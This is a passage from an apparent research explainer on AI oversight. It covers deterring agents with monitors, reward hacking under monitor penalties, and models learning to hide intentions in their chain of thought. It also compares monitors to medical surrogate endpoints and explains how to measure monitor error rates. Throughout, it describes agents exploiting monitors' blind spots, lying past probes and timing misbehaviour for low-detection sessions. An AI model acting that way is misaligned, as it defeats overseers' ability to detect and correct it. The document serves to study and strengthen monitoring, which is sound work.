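This is the deterrence condition. At s = 0.3, the loss must exceed 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 times the gain.

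Suppose the condition holds and inspecting a known violation is worth the cost (sV > k). Then no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the company always inspects, the agent complies, so the company could save money by stopping. Once it stops, the agent violates, and the company should start inspecting again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random with the right probabilities.

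Let x be the probability that the agent violates and q the probability that the company inspects. Each side will mix its choices only if both options are equally good for it. For the company, an inspection costs k and prevents xsV of harm on average, so:

x = k/(sV)

For the agent, the expected gain from a violation must equal the expected loss, (1 − qs)g = qsL, so:

q = g/(s(g + L))

Suppose an inspection takes an hour and catches 30% of violations, and each catch prevents 500 hours' worth of harm. The agent then violates in 1 session in 150. If the agent loses 4 times as much when caught as it gains when not caught, the company inspects two-thirds of its sessions. If the company raises that ratio to 9, it inspects only a third of them, but the agent still violates in 1 session in 150. Tsebelis argued that a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often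 people break it.

The company can halve the base rate of violations, to 1 session in 300, by halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the share of violations it catches. Better detection doesn't change the share of inspections that find a violation, though, because that share is xs, which equals k/V, or 1 in 500, whatever the value of s. A company that judged a better monitor only by how often its engineers found a violation would see no improvement, even though misbehaviour had halved.

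Whether a larger fine reduces violations depends on who receives it. In the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes inspection more attractive and reduces violations. An AI company collects no fine from its agent, so the simpler version, in which the inspector doesn't keep the fine, fits better.

Tsebelis's result also assumes two rational players who have settled into equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, instead simulated populations of citizens and inspectors who copy others who are doing better. Large penalties usually eliminated crime. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also worked well, and crime was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty stopped mattering.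 These results are partly due to the model's design, because once no criminals are left, there is nobody to copy crime from. But the simulation shows that Tsebelis's result is not a general law about penalties.

A company can also avoid this result by committing to an inspection rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector who announces a probability of inspection and uses a randomizing device that the other side can verify. The inspected party then complies for as long as inspections remain, and the inspector doesn't cut back when violations disappear. In the example with a loss of 4 times the gain, inspecting slightly more than two-thirds of sessions would end violations and take about 0.7 hours per session. Without the commitment, the company loses an average of 3.3 hours per session to inspections and uncaught violations.

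Few companies could inspect that much. The company described earlier has enough engineers to read 200 of its 100,000 daily logs. If it picked those logs at random and an engineer had a 30% chance of catching a violation in a log that contained one, the agent's loss would have to be about 1,700 times its gain.

### Whether AI systems can be deterred

An automated monitor can score every session, so the company doesn't have to inspect at random. The loss needed to deter an agent then depends on the detection rate it faces:

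| Detection rate | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 |
| 83% | 0.2 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 4% | 24 |

The monitor with one weak spot catches misbehaviour 83% of the time on average, but only 20% of the time when the agent knows the weak spot. To deter that agent, the loss from being caught has to be about 20 times as large as the average suggests. When the engineers can read only the 200 highest-scoring alarms, they reach 4% of the misbehaviour.

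False alarms weaken deterrence too. If the company also penalizes a share f of harmless sessions, an honest agent loses fL on average, and the condition becomes (s − f)L > (1 − s)g. For the example monitor, this raises the necessary loss from 2.2 to 2.7 times the gain.

It is unclear whether deterrence applies to AI systems. A threat can deter an agent only if the agent expects a loss, cares about it and plans around it. An agent with no aims beyond its current task can lose only that task. If it couldn't have finished the task honestly, it has nothing to lose by cheating, so no detection rate below 100% will deter it.

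An agent with longer-term aims has more to lose, because a company that catches one copy may retrain the model behind all of them. But such an agent may also have more to gain, and the condition depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. The agent may have little to lose if the company is about to replace the model anyway. The threat of retraining may also only make the agent wait for a session in which detection is less likely.

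Deterrence depends on the detection rate the agent expects, which may differ from the real one. The National Research Council attributed any deterrent effect of polygraph screening, and any confessions it prompts, to people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy. An agency therefore does best if its employees overrate the polygraph and its managers don't, which is hard to arrange because both hear the same claims. AI developers have an additional difficulty, because a model trained on public text may have learned monitors' detection rates from published tests.

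### Training against a monitor

Training can produce the same effects without any fear or planning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If a monitor's alarm lowers the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor doesn't detect, and training reinforces whichever earns more reward.

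In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could earn the reward by cheating. They penalized it when a monitor, a second language model, found a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. The penalty didn't reliably stop the cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions. Its written reasoning had been a good place to look for misbehaviour, but after the penalty, innocent-looking reasoning was much weaker evidence that the model had behaved.

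In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) asked whether a more accurate monitor would solve the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it earn full marks without solving them. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors had to judge its answers or its internal activity. They repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders. Qwen3-4B still ended up cheating in most runs, whether the monitor was a probe or a language model.

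They then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that the monitors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The real monitors made mistakes in patterns that the agent could learn to exploit during training. The simulated monitors made mistakes at random, so every way of cheating was equally likely to be caught, and their lowest detection rate was the same as their average.

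With the simulated monitor at 90%, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The deterrence condition applies here even though the model may not anticipate anything. Adding easier problems to training also reduced cheating, presumably because honest attempts then succeeded more often.

The simulated monitor can't be used in practice because it requires the true answer, but developers can look for monitors that stay more accurate during training. More capable language models lost less accuracy as monitors than weaker ones. Asking the monitor to reason before its verdict helped one model and hurt another. Heavier or more frequent penalties reduced cheating more but were more likely to teach evasion. Wong and colleagues applied their findings to medical conversations and short biographies, and some of their designs reduced cheating to its level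 before training. These results all come from one small model, so the effects may differ in size for larger ones.

Another approach uses the monitor only to choose which training examples to check carefully. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to look for lies in pairs of answers. Answers it flagged went to a simulated expert, who usually preferred the truth. The rest went to a simulated cheap reviewer, who preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The model then learned from these preferences.

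With a probe set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest model's answers after training were lies that the probe missed, compared with 14% for the largest model, which had 405 billion parameters. The improvement with size is encouraging, but a reader who saw only the 99% would expect far fewer undetected lies. Training rewarded the 1% that the probe missed. A probe trained on one kind of material could also raise an impractical number of false alarms on another.

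Researchers disagree about how strong the pressure has to be before a monitor becomes less reliable. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who found that a probe could be used as a penalty if training kept the model close enough to its original behaviour. Wong and colleagues also kept the model close to its original behaviour, but found that ordinary penalties still led it to evade the probe.

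### Keeping monitors out of training

OpenAI's policy is not to grade the chain of thought when training reasoning models. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, advise developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version of the model if training makes its reasoning harder to monitor. They don't rule out supervising the reasoning directly, because it might sometimes improve a model's behaviour enough to justify making the reasoning slightly harder to monitor.

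Reasoning monitors may keep working under some pressure because current models can't do sufficiently hard tasks without writing down intermediate steps. Pressure may more easily stop models from writing out reasoning they don't need than reasoning they do need. However, the necessary steps may look harmless, and some dangerous acts need little reasoning.

Companies have found it hard to follow the policy. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed it. If 8% of samples are faulty, a check of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing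 them all. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 1 sample in 10,000, and the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

OpenAI later discovered that it had made a similar mistake with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research reviewed the evidence, mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The tests could rule out a large effect but not a subtle one, such as a model no longer mentioning a worrying goal that it would otherwise have mentioned once in 1,000 sessions. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed such evidence.

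Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward may not be enough to keep it monitorable. Redwood notes that rewarding good-looking answers can also change the reasoning before them, and that new models often learn from the outputs of old ones, whose reasoning may already be misleading. An earlier OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggled to control their chain of thought in ways that would make monitoring harder. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the reasoning of more intelligent models to become harder to monitor, because better base models can do more without writing anything down, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase models' control over what they write. The study measured these two abilities, which it calls imperfect proxies for monitorability.

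### Secrecy, random checks and held-out monitors

A company can keep some of a monitor's value by hiding how it works. If the agent doesn't know which of the ten kinds of violation is hard to detect and picks one at random, its average chance of being caught is 83%, rather than the 20% it would face if it chose the hard-to-detect kind. But secrecy gives no protection during training, because the agent can learn the weak spots from the reward. It can also fail in use if an agent remembers which actions set off alarms. Secrecy also makes the developer's claims harder for outsiders to check.

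Random checks don't depend on the monitor's score, so an agent can't avoid them by looking harmless. They work best against persistent misbehaviour. If engineers read 200 of each day's 100,000 sessions at random, and an agent misbehaves in 1,000 sessions, they have an 86% chance of reading at least one of those. For an agent that misbehaves once, the chance is 0.2%. The engineers still have to recognize what they read, and each log they choose at random replaces one with a high score. If they chose all 200 at random, they would read about one real case every five days, compared with four a day from the highest-scoring alarms.

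A held-out monitor is one that developers never use to calculate rewards, so training doesn't directly teach the model to evade it. It can still lose accuracy if its blind spots overlap with those of a monitor used in training, because a model that learns to evade one may evade both. Developers can also select for low scores on the held-out monitor by accident, for example by training 20 versions of a model and releasing the one that triggers the fewest alarms. Korbak and colleagues warn of a similar effect when developers repeatedly use a reasoning monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks.

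If developers respond to a held-out monitor's alarm by retraining the model until the alarm stops, the monitor is no longer held out, and they need a different one to find out whether the misbehaviour has stopped too.

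## Using a proxy score to judge a model or a training change

A proxy that is good at judging single sessions can be useless for judging a change to the model. Suppose the company, which has so far used its monitor to judge single sessions, retrains its agent, and the new version sets off half as many alarms as the old one. The company would like to announce that the new version is safer, but it would then be using the monitor to judge a change to the model.

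When 1 session in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, the example monitor flags 5.026% of the old version's sessions. If the retraining had eliminated misbehaviour, the alarm rate would have dropped only to 5.000%. A halving of the alarm rate must therefore come almost entirely from harmless sessions that now look less suspicious, perhaps because the new version writes tidier code.

A more accurate monitor would reduce this problem, but a change can also affect the proxy and the outcome differently, as doctors learned from a trial of heart drugs.

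### Heart drugs that improved the proxy

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether these drugs also prevent deaths.

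As *Preliminary report* (1989) describes, the researchers first gave the drugs to patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients went on to the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to an active drug or a placebo. These are the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months:

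| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from abnormal rhythms and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, yet more than twice as many patients died. The extra beats were still a warning sign, and a doctor would have been right to use them to decide which patients to watch closely. The mistake was to assume that suppressing them would also remove the danger.

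### Prentice's criterion

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Prentice wrote the second condition for rates of death or relapse over time, but a simpler version has the same logic:

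P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient had should not help us predict the outcome. The CAST drugs failed this condition. They raised the death rate, and they could not have done so just by suppressing extra heartbeats unless having fewer of them were itself dangerous.

The criterion is hard to confirm. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a single trial usually has too little statistical power to show that a surrogate captures the full effect. Researchers therefore began combining many trials.

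### Across patients and across trials

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two levels at which a surrogate can work. At the individual level, patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the final outcome. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more. Researchers can check the individual level in any group of patients, but they need several randomized trials to check the trial level, because each treatment comparison supplies only one data point.

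Some women with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery. If no invasive cancer is left in the tissue that the surgeon removes, doctors call it a pathological complete response. In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, women with a complete response had relapses and similar events at 44% of the rate of other women. But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events, so the response rate was almost no help in judging a treatment.

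Other surrogates work at both levels. In HER2-positive breast cancer, a treatment's effect on survival without recurrence explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. Using this surrogate can save years, because it takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict outcomes for individual patients but fail to predict a treatment's effect, and all three could apply to AI monitors. One is that a treatment may have effects that the surrogate doesn't capture, such as a toxic side effect. Similarly, penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions from the monitor.

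Second, something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose difficult tasks make an agent more likely to cheat and also make its sessions long and messy, which raises its suspicion scores. The scores will then predict cheating across sessions. But training the agent to keep its sessions tidy will lower the scores without making the tasks easier or the agent less likely to cheat.

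Third, people act on the surrogate. Doctors may give patients without a complete response stronger treatment after surgery, which can cancel out the advantage of a drug that produces more complete responses. If a company's engineers fix whatever the monitor flags, a version with more alarms gets more fixes and may end up doing no more harm than a version with fewer.

A surrogate can also lose its validity over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of 10 trials found that effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that it fell because better treatments had become available for patients whose disease had worsened. An AI company that changes its models and safeguards every few months should expect its surrogates to lose validity sooner.

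### The German rule

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses the benefits of medical treatments. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) proposed numerical standards for surrogates in cancer research. The correlation R in these standards is between treatment effects on the surrogate and treatment effects on the outcome, across trials. If the studies behind it are highly reliable:

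- R of at least 0.85 validates the surrogate.
- R of 0.7 or less rejects it.
- Between 0.7 and 0.85, the surrogate's validity is unclear. A new treatment's effect on the surrogate then counts as evidence only if it exceeds the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect from which one can infer some effect on the outcome.

Less reliable studies support weaker conclusions. This table shows the strongest conclusion that IQWiG allows in each case:

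| Reliability of the studies | High correlation | Medium correlation, 95% confidence interval entirely above the threshold | Medium correlation, only the 80% interval entirely above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Proof | Proof | Indication |
| Limited | Indication | Indication | Hint |
| Moderate | Hint | Hint | None |
| Low | None | None | None |

The example monitor's correlation of 0.5 can't be compared with these cut-offs because it is a correlation across sessions. Its trial-level correlation could be higher or lower, and the balanced test set can't show which. The cut-offs are also partly a convention. IQWiG itself says that no threshold is generally accepted as proof of validity, and that a surrogate may be valid for one disease or type of treatment but not another.

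#### A worked threshold

Suppose the company has made six training changes. For each one, it compared the model with and without the change, and experts read enough sessions to measure the true effect on misbehaviour.

| Training change | Fall in alarm rate | Fall in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 13% |
| B | 20% | 1% |
| C | 30% | 34% |
| D | 40% | 42% |
| E | 50% | 25% |
| F | 60% | 53% |

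The correlation is 0.78, which is in IQWiG's middle range. The straight line that fits best is:

predicted fall in misbehaviour = 0.8 × fall in alarm rate

The changes scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 13.2 percentage points. For a new change that reduces alarms by x%, the 95% prediction interval is:

0.8x ± 2.78 × 13.2 × √(1 + 1/6 + (x − 35)²/1,750)

The 2.78 is the standard multiplier for a line fitted to six points. The average fall in alarms is 35%, and 1,750 is the sum of the squared distances from that average.

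If a new change cuts alarms by half, the line predicts 40% less misbehaviour, but the interval runs from a rise of 2% to a fall of 82%. The company therefore can't rule out that the change slightly increased misbehaviour. The interval excludes a rise only when alarms fall by about 54% or more, so 54% is the surrogate threshold effect. The threshold is this high largely because the company has data on only six past changes. With the same scatter and hundreds of changes, it would be about 32%.

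IQWiG compares a confidence interval with the threshold because the new measurement is uncertain too. If alarms fell by 60%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 68%, the result would not count as proof. The 80% interval would run from about 55% to 65%, so the result would count as an indication if the studies were highly reliable.

#### Whether anyone can meet the standard

IQWiG's rule is stricter than it looks, because a footnote requires the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval to reach 0.85 as well. *Correlation between pathologic complete response, event-free survival/disease-free survival and overall survival* (2023), whose authors include employees of the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, covers the most common type of breast cancer. Across 32 comparisons and more than 35,000 patients, effects on survival without recurrence had a correlation of 0.91 with effects on overall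 survival. The correlation still counted as moderate because its interval started at 0.83. A new drug would have to cut the rate of recurrence or death by 27% before anyone could infer that it prolonged life at all. When the researchers weighted the trials differently, the required cut was only 11%, so the threshold can be quite uncertain.

With five trials, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.99 for its confidence interval to lie entirely above 0.85. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated how often surrogates with a true correlation of 0.85 would pass. The threshold method passed them more often than the correlation method in every scenario. But with five trials of 1,000 patients each, and treatments that cut both surrogate and final-outcome events by 30%, the threshold method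 provided proof only about 40% of the time. That rate exceeded 80% when treatments cut both by half, which few treatments do.

Buch and Schönstein propose looser rules, and they work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from them. Their results do show that failing IQWiG's test is weak evidence against a surrogate when there are few trials, but not that an unvalidated surrogate is safe to use. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* looked at 73 approved uses of cancer drugs with no documented survival benefit. For 35 of them, it found no published study of whether the surrogate predicted survival. The correlation was high for 10 of the other 38, medium for 7 and low for 21.

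### Estimating how common a behaviour is

A moderate proxy can do much better when the company wants to know how common a behaviour is. It doesn't need to know which alarms are real, because it can correct the total for the monitor's average errors. Real cases and harmless ones both contribute to the alarm rate:

alarm rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Prevalence is the medical name for the base rate. Solving for it gives:

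prevalence = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. If the example monitor raises alarms on 5.5% of sessions, the estimated prevalence is (5.5 − 5)/(31 − 5), or about 1.9%. Most of those alarms are false, but with 100,000 sessions, chance alone would vary the estimate only between about 1.4% and 2.5%. That is why Hall and Thompson could recommend imperfect AI auditors for this purpose.

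However, the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is actually 5.5% instead of 5%, the same number of alarms implies a prevalence of zero. Collecting more sessions doesn't help, because the error is the same in all of them.

A low alarm rate can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of customer-facing agents and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it raised no alarms, and no formula can recover the true failure rate from that. The paper concludes that an alarm rate near zero is uninformative, which I think is slightly too strong. If a monitor were known to catch 20% of cases of every kind, no alarms in 1,000 sessions would suggest a prevalence below about 1.5%. But a monitor that catches a fifth of cases overall may catch none of the kind that is occurring.

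### Comparing two versions of a model

When a company compares two versions, a constant error in the false positive rate matters less, because it affects both estimates. If the monitor's error rates are the same for both versions:

difference in prevalence = difference in alarm rate / (detection rate − false positive rate)

This condition reverses Prentice's, which requires a surrogate endpoint to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome because the surrogate comes between the two. A monitor scores behaviour that has already happened, so the score should depend only on whether the agent misbehaved, and not on which version of the agent it was.

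Training can easily break this condition. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 2% of sessions and the new one in 4%. The new version also describes its work more reassuringly, which lowers all its monitor scores by 0.4 standard deviations. The monitor's false positive rate then drops from 5% to 2%, and its detection rate drops from 31% to 19%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of misbehaviour | 2% | 4% |
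| Alarm rate | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Estimate using the old error rates | 2% | Below zero |

Alarms have fallen by half while misbehaviour has doubled. A company that used the old error rates would conclude that it had eliminated the problem.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real data. Language models graded two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's detection rate (the share of correct answers it recognized) minus its false positive rate was 0.53 for the first model's answers and 0.18 for the second's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, a comparison in biology confidently favoured the wrong one. The correction for judge error divides by the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so the weaker the judge, the more any mismatch in error rates distorts the estimate. For the example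 monitor, this difference is 0.26, and an unnoticed change of 1 percentage point in the false positive rate shifts the estimated prevalence by nearly 4 points.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. Another method, called PPI++, starts from a sample that people have labelled for the version in question, and uses the monitor only to refine the result:

prevalence = share of real cases in the labelled sample + λ × (alarm rate in all sessions − alarm rate in the labelled sample)

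The weight λ is small when the monitor is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, this method was more stable than applying one set of error rates to both models. It suits behaviour that occurs in 2% of sessions, since a sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 cases. If the behaviour occurred in 1 in 1,000 sessions, the same sample would contain about two cases, too few to tell the company much about whether the new version is better.

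### Safety benchmarks as proxies

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for scoring models. Developers often report safety benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers take a higher score to mean a safer model.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmark scores simply track general ability. It combined several ability tests into one capability score, which explained about 70% of the variation between models on those tests, and correlated that score with each safety benchmark. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, while different ability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with each other. A developer could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by building a bigger model and present that as progress in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".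 The paper adds that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

Later work supports that caution. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near zero or negative. This may partly be because these concepts are broad, so two valid tests of bias can measure different things.

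Some benchmarks seem to measure the wrong thing. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for a commercial model. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

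*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for agents. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and R-Judge measures whether a model can tell safe records of agents' work from unsafe ones. Among the 18 models that completed both tests and a third one, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but recognized only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well.

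Wang and colleagues also show that a small comparison can mislead. With seven models, good scores on AgentHarm seemed to go with poor recognition of safe records (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. The most encouraging result was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of compliance with disguised harmful requests, after adjusting for general knowledge. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues note that none of their outcomes measures harm in actual use.

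### What trial-level validation would take

All three benchmark studies compare models, much as a medical study might compare patients. Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show that a training change that raises a model's score also makes it less harmful. To test that, researchers would have to measure how each of several safety interventions changes the same model's benchmark score and the harm it does. They could then fit a line to those changes, as in the example with six training changes. None of the three studies does this, and it's unclear whether anyone has. Wong and colleagues' experiments on cheating come close, because they compared many ways of training a model in a setting where the true rate of cheating was known. But they used one small model and were designed to compare monitors, not to validate a surrogate.

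AI developers can train ten versions of a small model in weeks and give each the same tasks, whereas ten drug trials take years and thousands of patients. Measuring harm without relying on the proxy is harder. For common problems such as overselling, experts can label a random sample of sessions. For sabotage, researchers would probably have to build models with a known tendency to sabotage and check whether the proxy correctly ranks treatments for removing it. IQWiG's warning about transferring results would then apply, because a proxy that works for sabotage researchers trained into a model may not work for sabotage that arises by itself.

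Until such evidence exists, a company could copy how the US Food and Drug Administration treats complete responses in breast cancer. The agency accepts them as grounds for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues consider this clinically defensible but statistically ambiguous, since nobody has shown that complete response works as a surrogate at the trial level. A company could similarly limit a version with fewer alarms to a small group of users, or keep it away from the payment software, until experts have checked a random sample of its sessions.

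## How accurately the monitor's error rates must be known

The example monitor's detection rate of 31% and false positive rate of 5% come from a test on 2,000 sessions, and every calculation so far has treated them as exact. A test on 2,000 other sessions would give slightly different rates. If the test sessions were unlike the agent's real work, both rates could be badly wrong, and a bigger test of the same kind wouldn't help.

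### What a small test can show

Suppose developers run a monitor on 30 sessions in which an agent misbehaved, and it catches 27. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The monitor may therefore miss anything from 2% to 27% of real cases.

For false alarms, developers often want to know what it means if a test produces none. If the true false positive rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in n harmless sessions is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

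(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. That is 3 times 10,000, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Public test sets are much smaller. METR's *MALT* (2025) includes 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless, so a monitor with no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* adds 550 harmless runs to a collection of attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI both use to test monitors. A monitor with no false alarms on those 550 could still have a rate of 0.55%. At that rate, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 80% detection, the odds that an alarm is real would be 1 to 7, compared with even odds for the strict monitor.

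These limits also assume that the sessions are independent. MALT has about 27 transcripts per task, and a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless attempt at a task may well flag the others. If each task has m sessions and the monitor's errors on the same task have a correlation of ρ, n sessions contain about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 50 tasks, 20 sessions on each and a ρ of 0.2, the 1,000 sessions are equivalent to about 208 independent ones.

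A company can easily get harmless sessions from its own traffic. When misbehaviour is rare, the share of sessions that raise an alarm is close to a weak monitor's false positive rate, so the company can estimate that rate without labelling any sessions. Sessions with real misbehaviour are much harder to collect, because nobody knows which ones they are.

How precisely the rates must be known depends on the decision. The example monitor's test puts the detection rate between about 28% and 34% and the false positive rate between about 3.8% and 6.5%. Even with the least favourable combination, an alarm has odds of about 1 to 230. A second look at the log is worthwhile at any odds better than 1 to 500, so narrowing these ranges would not change the engineers' decision. Reading the logs would be a mistake only if the true detection rate were below 10% or the false positive rate above 15%. Errors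 that large are very unlikely to arise by chance alone, but an unrepresentative test could produce them.

Suspending an agent has a cost ratio of 20. With 80% detection, suspension after an alarm is justified if the false positive rate is below 1.6%, and about 190 harmless sessions without a false alarm are enough to show that the rate is this low. A developer needs the 30,000 sessions only for a stronger claim than this decision requires.

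### Why measured accuracy is often too high

Spectrum bias arises when the cases in a test are easier or harder than those in actual use. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of blatant misbehaviour and 30% of subtle misbehaviour. It will catch 84% of the cases in a test where nine-tenths are blatant, but 36% in actual use if nine-tenths of the real cases are subtle.

*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* illustrates how much a change of test set can matter. The researchers tried many combinations of prompt and model on simulated sabotage. The best had an AUC of 0.993 on that data but 0.939 on a separate set of reward hacking examples. If the scores of harmful and harmless runs follow bell curves of equal width, its detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 97% to 71%. Part of the drop may come from selection, since the best of many combinations usually owes some of its score to luck.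 But the reward hacking in the second set was "egregious", so the monitor could do even worse on subtle cases.

Before deployment, developers have no real cases of the harm they fear, so they have to construct them. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines how much the measured miss rate depends on the method of producing attacks, keeping the agent, monitor and tasks the same. Some earlier researchers measured what an agent could get past a monitor if it tried, to put an upper limit on its ability to sabotage. That is a sensible basis for a cautious decision, but it may greatly overstate how much a monitor misses when the agent is careless and not trying to evade it.

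If all the attacks in a test come from one model and all the harmless runs from another, a monitor can score well by telling the two models apart. The 550 harmless runs for MonitoringBench prevent this by matching 550 attacks in task, format and model.

Verification bias arises when people check mainly the cases that raised an alarm. In a million sessions, the example monitor flags 310 real cases and misses 690. Suppose engineers read every flagged session but only 1% of the others (about 9,500 sessions). They find all 310 flagged cases and about 7 of the 690 missed ones. If they count only the cases they found, the monitor seems to have caught 310 of 317, or 98%.

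Multiplying the 7 by 100 corrects for this, because the engineers read one unflagged session in 100. The resulting estimate is right on average, at about 31%, but because 7 is a small count, chance alone could put it anywhere from about 18% to 52%, even after 9,500 hours of reading. Zhang faced a similar problem when measuring misconduct by coding agents. A second model sceptically checked the cases that the first had flagged as severe, which can remove false alarms but can't find missed cases. Zhang also compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, which can reveal misses.

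Wrong labels can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. Besides the reviewed runs, MALT contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without checking each one, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If 6% are wrong, a monitor that catches 87% of real cases and flags 5% of harmless runs would flag 9.9% of the presumed harmless runs, making its false positive rate look nearly twice as high as it is. METR therefore reports its monitoring results only on the reviewed runs.

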